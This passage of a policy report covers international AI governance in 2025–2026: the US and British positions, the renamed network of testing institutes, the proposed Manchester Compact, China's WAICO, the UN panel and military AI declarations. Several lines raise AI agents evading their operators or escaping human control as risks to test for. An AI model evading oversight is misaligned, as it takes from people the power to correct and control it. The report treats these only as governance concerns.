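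Industry pressure also does not fully explain the American position. An administration that promises never to "stifle" AI suits companies that want to build quickly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though their government did not. Microsoft and Meta also joined the launch of the UN's dialogue on AI governance in September 2025, which the American government did not attend. There, Meta recommended the American action plan to other countries, while Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for help for countries that lack AI infrastructure. If the government had followed its largest AI companies, it would probably have attended the launch and signed more texts.

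Trump's view of competition probably matters more. In September 2026 he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. A few days later, Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate much with China by asking why he would want to do anything when the United States was leading.

### Why the United States stayed in the Network

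The United States remained a member of the Network throughout. American officials do not seem to have explained the apparent contradiction, but Kratsios objected to central control, and the Network has none. Its members share methods for testing AI, which a government can do while rejecting a global regulator.

Membership also serves the policy of spreading American standards. The Network's first guidance document builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", according to AISI. Evaluators in other countries who follow it will use methods that come partly from an American agency. China is not a member and cannot shape the guidance from inside, which removes another of the administration's objections to international bodies. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of representing American interests abroad, which would be harder outside the Network.

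Inertia may also explain continued membership, because belonging requires little and leaving would take a decision. The apparent American absence from the second and third joint tests suggests limited interest. But the second test finished in February 2025, so the members must have planned it while Biden was still president, and the change of government cannot be the only reason for low American involvement.

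### Britain's different objection

Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, but it gave nearly the opposite explanation. Vance had complained of too much regulation, whereas a British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

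Some observers doubted the British government's explanation for its refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to find anything in the text that the government would disagree with. At the time, Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Trump, and a spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US."

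Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, propose economic growth as a third explanation. They describe British policy as swinging between limiting the risks of AI and maximising growth from it. Theresa May's government stressed growth in 2017. Boris Johnson's and Rishi Sunak's governments became more cautious, and Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, moved back towards growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 presented light regulation as a strength. The government also repeatedly delayed a planned AI bill and replaced the chair of the competition regulator with someone who had close ties to the technology sector. Critch and Luke think ministers feared companies would invest elsewhere if Britain regulated models more strictly.

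The order of events supports Critch and Luke, because Starmer's government commissioned the plan in its first months, before Trump won the election of November 2024. But a wish for growth explains the delay to the bill better than it explains the refusal in Paris. The Paris statement was not binding, and France signed it despite wanting investment just as much. A wish for growth also does not explain the complaint that the text was too weak on security. The three motives are compatible, and ministers may have found it easy to refuse a text they thought weak when signing it might also have annoyed Washington.

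Three days after the summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The focus on security matched the government's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement. But the change also removed two subjects that the new American administration disliked, so it is weak evidence of whether the government was motivated more by security or by a wish to align with that administration.

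### From coordinator to the Manchester Compact

Britain, still under Starmer, became the Network's coordinator in December 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain would use the role to "make trust the foundation of progress", and the government linked this to new jobs and business growth. Britain could therefore lead a group of testers while pursuing a growth policy at home. When it announced the role, the government did not mention that the American institute had been the first chair or explain why it no longer led.

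By September 2026 Andy Burnham, also from the Labour Party, was prime minister. That month he offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In November his government signed the Paris Call, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Britain had found these kinds of security questions missing from the 2025 statement, so the signature is consistent with its earlier explanation. But Britain had also complained that the 2025 statement was unclear about enforcement, and the Paris Call is no clearer about who would enforce it.

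Burnham made his own proposal on 30 November, before a committee of members of parliament. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
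- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's stated reason was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department, which Burnham said AI had probably assisted, made the danger easier to explain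 to voters.

In this case technical capacity and domestic politics worked together. Without an institute like AISI, a prime minister would have had to rely more on companies or foreign governments for the same warning. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier models, improving cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

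The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although parliament is pressing it for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Twycross had written in 2025, under Starmer, that any British law must fit within a broader global approach. A good argument for this order is that most frontier developers are foreign and could avoid a purely British rule. As long as the talks last, it also lets a government postpone a law that industry may dislike.

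The United States will be hard to persuade. The G20 normally works by consensus, and Kratsios has rejected the idea of global governance. But the American accord with companies already provides for internal controls and outside auditors, which overlap with two of Burnham's guardrails. Trump's officials might accept a compact that described such practices and left each country to apply them, but they would very probably refuse one that created an international body to check on American companies. AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and these may show which kind of compact Britain has in mind.

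### Did the Network change more than its name?

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, ten months after the British institute did and six months after the American one. The official explanation was a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, emphasizing testing and evaluation methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The table compares the Network's work before and after the name change.

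| | November 2024 to November 2025 | December 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Members | ten | the same ten |
| Stated priorities | research, testing, guidance, inclusion | the science of measurement and evaluation |
| Joint tests | three exercises, the last on agents | apparently no fourth exercise by July 2026; a project by South Korea and Singapore |
| Research on specific harms | AI-generated content | little beyond questions of method |
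| Guidance | plans for common best practices | agreed principles, then a first guide for evaluators |
| Next subject | agents | further best practices, especially for agents |

On one reading, only the name changed, and the new one describes what the group was already doing and is easier for the American government to accept. The members had already listed testing and shared guidance among their priorities in 2024, and a guide follows naturally from three joint exercises. Agents were on the agenda before and after the change. The members still discuss dangerous material, as in the Canadian institute's advice on openness.

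On the other reading, the members gave up part of their purpose. The term "measurement" leaves open which risks matter, since an institute can measure a model's skill at accounting as rigorously as its skill at making weapons. AISI now presents the guidance as serving "a wide spectrum of needs" for governments and businesses, and promoting trusted adoption. The first guide leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks. Inclusion was once a separate priority but now appears mainly as advice on testing in several languages or on a small budget.

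The evidence fits a change of emphasis better than a change of work. The members have moved from running tests together to writing down how to test, and they have started with the less dangerous subjects. They might have done the same under the old name, because basic methods are easier to agree on. The planned guidance on agents will provide better evidence. If it covers how to find out whether an agent can evade its operators, the members will still be working on safety in the original sense, but if it deals only with whether agents complete office tasks reliably, a change of work will look much more likely.

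In May 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also took "safety" out of the name of its AI consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promotes American AI technology. It is continuing some earlier work, and one of its six task groups is restarting work on chemical and biological security. But FedScoop points out that NIST had not published records of the old consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work the agency has kept.

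### One refusal, two explanations

The American and British governments gave opposing reasons for their refusals in February 2025, and most of what they did next also pointed in opposite directions. A count of refusals would miss this difference and might suggest that Britain was following its ally. The stated reasons do not settle whether it was, since a British government that wanted to please Trump would have been unlikely to say so.

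Britain signed the Paris Call without the United States in November 2026, but by then it had a different prime minister and much more alarming test results, so the signature is weaker evidence of Starmer's motives in 2025. Decisions that one government makes at about the same time are more informative. Trump's administration signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology six days after the Paris meeting, so it does not object to joint declarations as such. It seems to object to texts that could lead to shared limits on AI development.

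Domestic politics also does not always predict a country's participation, because many new leaders leave it unchanged even though they have the power to change it. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit under a conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, succeeded him in June 2025, but South Korea stayed in the Network and hosted its meeting in July 2026. In Canada, Justin Trudeau's government joined the Network and signed the 2025 Paris statement, and his successor Mark Carney's government signed both of the 2026 declarations.

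## Development and sovereignty: India, the UN and the China-led organisation

In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain chose not to sign a text that they could easily have signed. Most developing countries have had fewer such choices, and many want something different from AI cooperation. Their governments tend to worry less about an unreleased model in California than about whether their own hospitals, schools and companies will be able to use AI, and who will set the terms. Since 2025 they have gained two new forums, one at the United Nations and one led by China. India's choices are especially informative because it could take part in almost any group.

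### Computing, skills and models first

Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that ranks capacity-building first may still care about safety, and the result does not separate rich governments from poor ones. But most UN members are developing countries, so their priorities probably shaped the governments' ranking.

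The distribution of computing power helps to explain this ranking. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. A country with very little computing power will struggle to train models in its own languages, and its best researchers have a good reason to leave.

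Most countries therefore depend on technology that they neither develop nor fully control. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. The Chinese models may look more dependable after the American shutdown of June 2026, but a country needs its own computers and engineers to run them.

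Some countries are trying to avoid this choice by pooling resources. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. An African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies, so that a ministry's computing bill does not rise whenever its currency falls against the dollar.

By comparison, frontier risk can look like someone else's responsibility, because the developers are abroad and a small country has little power over them. When much of the population is still offline, a minister would find it hard to justify assigning scarce engineers to study whether a model might escape its operators' control.

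### Rules written without them

Some governments also object to how the rules are made. Nobody outside the Network could vote on its guidance or choose the languages for its tests. The UN panel similarly attributes the AI divide to countries' unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access.

The Network's guidance is voluntary, so for now a government outside it loses little. That could change if foreign regulators or large customers began to require the Network's testing methods. A software company in Tanzania would then have to meet a standard that its government had no part in writing. But a common standard could also save that company money. Chatham House argues that shared evaluation methods would let developers in less advanced countries show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for certification each time. Governments outside the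 Network therefore have more reason to object to being left out of writing a common standard than to having one.

### What testing offers a country that only uses AI

A country that imports AI models also takes on their faults. It usually cannot see how developers trained the models, and it may have few people able to check them. In the Network's tests, safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, so people in developing countries may be less protected when they use the same product.

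Open models make testing more important because a company can't fix a dangerous flaw in copies that people have already downloaded. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the flaw for everyone at once. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, Veronika Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. The models that are cheapest for a poor country may therefore need the most testing.

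Some harms also reach countries that hardly use AI. A criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital's computers in any country, and a weakly defended hospital is an easier target.

This is a good reason to want somebody to test models, but a weaker reason to join the Network, since outsiders can read much of what its members publish. It also does not address the complaint about priorities. A health ministry that needs to know whether a model gives sound advice in Amharic cannot learn that from a test of whether the model helps to make weapons. Training local evaluators would help with both kinds of testing, and a government could reasonably count that as development spending.

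### WAICO's design and founders

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) dates the initiative to 26 July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

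*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises WAICO's charter. Under the charter, WAICO is formally independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

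Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed at the end of July. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, had counted 38 founding members by 9 November. China does not appear to have published a single complete list, but official statements and news reports together name 20 of the 38.

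| Date of signing | Founders named | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela | 29 |
| 30 July 2026 | Dominica | 30 |
| 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | 37 |
| By 9 November 2026 | one more, not named | 38 |

Most of the missing names are African or Asian. Ten African states signed on the first day, but only Ethiopia is identified. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO had few African participants. Those ten states are more than a third of the 29 founders, but a small share of Africa's 54 states. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed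 the signing. Many governments were therefore interested enough to attend but did not sign, at least at first.

Unlike the Network, WAICO rests on a treaty, so joining involves legal steps. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo said China was the first to do so. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). China therefore seems to keep the treaty's records as well as host the organisation. Guo was still promising in November to get WAICO working, so it was probably not fully in operation then.

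WAICO's budget, members' contributions and voting rules do not appear to be public, so it is still unclear who controls the organisation. In August, Blablová noted that little was known about its funding or how it would function. Equal votes would give Togo as much formal say as China, but China would have far more influence in practice if it paid most of the bills and supplied most of the staff. A government that signed without settling these points took a risk, unless it expected membership to require little of it.

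WAICO's safety role is equally vague. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (Парламентская газета, 2026) gives Russia's account of its aims, which include wider access to AI and the promotion of "safe, ethical and trustworthy" systems. WAICO has no announced programme for testing models. Blablová thinks it could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models, which would be useful given how many countries run them. A separate Chinese proposal goes further towards such testing. In Geneva in July, CAICT, one of the institutions behind China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models.

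### What the founders say they want

Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that membership reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It also praised the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not mention any particular project, loan or supply of computing power, so its statement gives only general support to the idea that Ethiopia joined for development.

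Russia gave a more diplomatic reason. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Maria Zakharova, described AI as another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Russia is a military power with its own AI companies, so the needs of poor countries do not explain every founder's decision to join.

At the conference in July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). That would be fewer than 40 places each if China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, which represents developing countries at the UN. Xi also promised cooperation centres with other regions and a weather warning system that uses AI.

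Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and anyone can download China's open models, so a government could benefit from much of this without joining WAICO. Blablová suspects that the organisation is mainly a new framework for work that China already does with individual countries. If so, a founding member may gain little extra help, but it might still hope for better treatment from Beijing or a say in how the help develops.

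Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, is more worried. He expects China to use WAICO to spread a model of internet governance in which states control information and human rights get little attention. China could do this gradually by training officials and setting technical standards. Caster's concern is plausible given China's domestic policy, but WAICO has done too little so far for anyone to test it.

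### Kazakhstan and other founders with ties to both sides

Kazakhstan is the only country publicly named as both a founder of WAICO and a backer of the Call for Control, and it also belongs to Pax Silica. The 18 unnamed founders may include other backers of the Call.

Kazakhstan's stated reasons for joining Pax Silica are mostly economic. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, officials say the country wants to be more than a supplier of raw materials. They hope to process critical minerals at home, attract high-tech factories, build data centres and train engineers. They also describe Pax Silica as a new framework for cooperation with the United States.

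President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had already backed China's plan for AI cooperation and praised China's digital achievements at a business meeting in Beijing, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan*. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has minerals that the United States wants. Joining every group lets it seek investment from each side without depending on any one of them. This explains its support for the Call for Control less well, since the Call offers no investment. Kazakhstan may have signed out of real concern about frontier AI, for prestige, or because signing had no drawbacks.

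At least seven of the 19 named founders other than China have joined or endorsed something that Western governments led.

| WAICO founder | Western-led initiatives |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Bletchley Declaration, OECD principles, GPAI |
| Georgia | Council of Europe convention |
| Indonesia | Bletchley Declaration, Seoul ministers' statement |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica, Call for Control |
| Laos | friends group of the Hiroshima Process |
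| Serbia | GPAI |
| Vietnam | friends group of the Hiroshima Process |

These ties vary in strength. Georgia signed a treaty on AI and human rights, while Laos and Vietnam only support a voluntary process. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI, a continuing organisation whose members are now 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### A panel and a dialogue open to every state

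The UN route began with broad agreement. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution setting the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian).

The choice of experts was more contentious. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 states did not vote. The result shows wide support for the panel and very little open opposition, but it does not show whether the states that did not vote support it.

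The members come from all five UN regional groups, and their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In their first report, published in July, the experts warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. They also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

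This restraint probably makes the panel easier for governments to accept, because a minister can use its findings without endorsing an American, Chinese or European programme. It also leaves others to decide how to act on the findings.

All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. One of its four themes was the AI divide, and another was safe and trustworthy AI, so governments did not have to choose between them. The United States had voted against the panel's members but still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

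The UN appeals to states outside the Network because they can take part without an invitation or an AI safety institute. They can bring up the cost of computing or the lack of models in their languages, and they keep full control of their own laws. China also favours working through the UN, but a small country can support that approach without joining anything China leads.

The same features limit what the forum can achieve. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report found the Geneva talks abstract. Chatham House points out that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and sees more promise in modest technical work, such as Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages. The Network already works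 on some of these subjects, but Costa Rica is not a member.

The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session scheduled, in New York in May 2027. Governments that want the Dialogue to continue after that will have to agree on it soon.

### India's institute and its summit

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's first meeting. The institute works through a group of universities and research bodies rather than one large laboratory. Much of its early work was on bias, deepfakes and privacy.

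India's AI spending strongly favours development. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. It assigned about 44 percent of this to computing power and only about 0.2 percent to safe and trusted AI. The gap is very large, even considering that computing costs much more than most safety research and that these original plans predate the institute.

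India likewise put access and development at the centre of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit series had begun with frontier safety at Bletchley and moved towards innovation and investment in Paris. More than 80 countries, including Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It was the first main declaration in the series since Bletchley that both the United States and China had signed.

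The declaration won endorsements easily because it committed signatories to little. It was voluntary, and its proposals included a charter on spreading access to AI resources and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The American government could endorse it while still rejecting global governance, because the declaration created no authority over American companies. India had shown that rivals would sign a declaration about access, but not that they would agree on limits.

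### Strategic autonomy or no invitation?

The United States was the Network's first chair, and most members are American allies. India may have stayed out because of strategic autonomy, its long-standing policy of working with competing powers without letting any of them control its choices.

But India has accepted much closer association with Washington elsewhere. It was a founding member of GPAI, joined Pax Silica during India's own summit, and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Pax Silica is more openly directed against dependence on China than the Network is, so India should have little trouble accepting the Network's voluntary guidance on running benchmarks.

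Timing is a better explanation, because India had not announced an institute when the members first met, and the Network has not admitted anyone since. There is no public record that India asked to join or turned down an offer. The members' plan to meet at India's summit suggests that relations were friendly, though meeting in a country is much easier than admitting it as a member.

Lack of an invitation does not fully explain India's absence, because the founders admitted Kenya even though it had no institute. They may have wanted an African member, or India may have shown no interest. If the Network began to admit new members, and Germany joined but India did not apply, indifference or a wish for autonomy would look more likely.

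Autonomy better explains India's distance from China. India is not among the named founders of WAICO, and reports that highlighted Russia and Brazil would very likely have mentioned it too. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the leaders of that ten-country security and economic group issued a declaration on AI cooperation in the names of every member state except India. India has also refused for years to endorse China's Belt and Road investment programme in the group's joint statements.

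India's AI policy favours the United States over China. It works with the United States where it expects technology or investment, and stays out of organisations that China leads. Its absence from the Call for Control and the Paris Call is harder to explain. India may dislike the idea of outside verification, may not want to sign texts that other countries drafted, or may never have been invited to sign.

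### Are two blocs forming?

Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. There is some evidence for this, as no Network member or G7 country is a publicly named founder of WAICO. China is outside Pax Silica, and the United States is outside WAICO.

Beyond the two leaders and their closest partners, the division is much less clear. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, while most countries belong to neither. Brazil, Serbia and Georgia combine WAICO membership with Western-led commitments, and the United Arab Emirates belongs to BRICS but also signed the San Francisco Declaration. So far, neither group appears to require members to give up anything on the other side, as a true bloc would.

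Membership lists may understate the split, however. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. A ministry that builds its services around Chinese models, or a country whose data centres depend on American chips, may later find it expensive to switch, whatever its government has signed. Many Pax Silica members want assurances of continued access to American frontier models, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe. If Washington made that access conditional on staying out of WAICO, or Beijing put a similar condition on its help, governments like Kazakhstan's would have to choose.

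## Agreements on military AI and who signs them

A government with military plans for AI might avoid any safety agreement that could later limit those plans, but joining the Network carries little risk of that. Its members test models that companies offer to the public, including whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they do not test each other's military systems. Governments discuss those systems in separate forums, where most of the Network's members have signed voluntary principles. The United States signed such principles in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026.

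### Separate forums for military AI

Since 2014 governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These talks leave out many military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence or recommending targets to a commander. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to cover the wider subject, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. They also sponsored resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024 and 2025, which brought the discussion to every member state.

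The UN often keeps civilian AI separate from military AI too, but leaving weapons out of a text does not guarantee agreement on it. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

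### The American declaration

The United States launched its own principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in The Hague in February 2023. Endorsing states agree that military AI must comply with international law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. At every stage from development to use, they should weigh its risks and benefits and reduce unintended bias and accidents (the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reprints the text).

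That November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) announced that 45 states had joined the United States to begin carrying out the declaration's ten measures. The total soon reached 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and was 58 by the end of 2024. The endorsing states included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which are all in the Network, but not China, the South China Morning Post reported.

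The declaration is not a treaty. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, a March 2024 commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, still called it "a blueprint for a growing consensus". The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn it, but there is little sign that American officials are still seeking new signatories, so its practical status is uncertain.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

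REAIM has held three summits, each of which produced a voluntary text.

| Summit | Governments attending | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 80 | 57 | signed | signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | signed | attended, did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | did not sign | did not sign |

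In The Hague in 2023, governments agreed on a 25-point call to action under which people would remain responsible for decisions that involve military AI. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, although Courthouse News counted 60 on the day and said that 20 other governments attended without signing. China is on the official list, so *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, wrongly says that China stayed out of the 2023 text.

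The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action, had more practical detail. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported it. The Manila Times (2024) reported that they agreed humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also wanted to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not support the text.

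The nuclear clause was probably not China's main objection, because two months later Xi and Biden agreed on much the same principle. China may have preferred to exchange that promise directly with the United States. China's preference for the UN is a weaker explanation. In The Hague, Chinese officials had already recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, but China still signed.

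The text from A Coruña in Spain, *Pathways to Action*, is about putting the earlier principles into practice. REAIM (2026) invites states to:

- test each system for the particular uses they have in mind
- review whether new weapons are legal
- keep records so that investigators can later trace who decided what
- train operators before they use a system in the field
- consider ways to contact one another in a crisis

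Software that advises commanders should support their judgement rather than replace it, but how closely people must be involved depends on the situation. The text does not ban any weapon.

It also has no clause on nuclear weapons. The summits' expert commission had recommended a binding agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. This can't be the whole explanation, since Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had all endorsed the Seoul text. They may have been willing to accept a voluntary sentence but not a step towards a treaty.

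Signatures came in slowly after A Coruña. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Only 33 of those governments had also signed in The Hague in 2023. The other 12, including Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine, had not. Another 24 governments signed in 2023 but not in 2026, including Malaysia, Qatar, Serbia and the two largest powers.

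### How five countries compare

The Hague and A Coruña columns below follow the official lists. The columns for the other two texts are based on announcements and news reports that name only some of the signatories, so where Israel or Poland is marked "not named", it may still have signed.

| Country | The Hague, 2023 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
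| China | signed | absent | absent | absent |
| United States | signed | led it | signed | absent |
| Israel | absent | not named | not named | absent |
| Japan | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Poland | signed | not named | not named | absent |

Japan, a founder of the Network, has endorsed all four texts, including the one that its main ally, the United States, did not sign. Israel is missing from both official lists and is not a member of the Network.

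The American government's absence from A Coruña fits its wider change of policy under Trump. A few days before the summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* predicted that the United States would not drive the talks as it had before. But that same month, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was about access to AI. Neither government was refusing joint statements in general, so the military subject or the greater detail of the A Coruña text probably mattered.

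Poland's absence is part of a regional pattern. Five of the 27 EU countries are missing from the A Coruña list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five had signed in The Hague, and they do not appear to have explained why they did not sign this time. Four of them border Russia and may have wanted to avoid limiting their military options, although Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, signed, as did Ukraine, which is at war with it. Some of the five may just be slow, since ten governments joined the list after the summit closed.

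### Do civilian partners also sign the military texts?

Eight of the nine countries with their own seat in the Network endorsed the A Coruña text; the United States did not. Thirteen of the 20 countries that backed the Call for Control (65 percent) also endorsed it, compared with 23 percent of all UN members. Only two of the 20 publicly named founders of WAICO, Georgia and Pakistan, endorsed it.

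Governments that take part in Western-led civilian work on AI safety are much more likely than others to sign texts on military AI. This does not show that one leads to the other, because European governments make up much of both groups and many of them sign international declarations of all kinds. The organisers of the civilian and military texts may also have approached the same partners.

Estonia and Latvia are exceptions. Seven months after the summit in A Coruña, both backed the Call for Control, which asks for international oversight of frontier AI, but they had not endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates did the same. Pakistan is an exception in the other direction. It has nuclear weapons and has neither joined the Network nor backed the Call for Control, but it signed in both Seoul and A Coruña.

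Pakistan and Ukraine also show that governments give up little by signing. A state can endorse all of *Pathways to Action* and still buy the same drones, as long as it tests them and keeps a person accountable for their use.

### Why governments hold back

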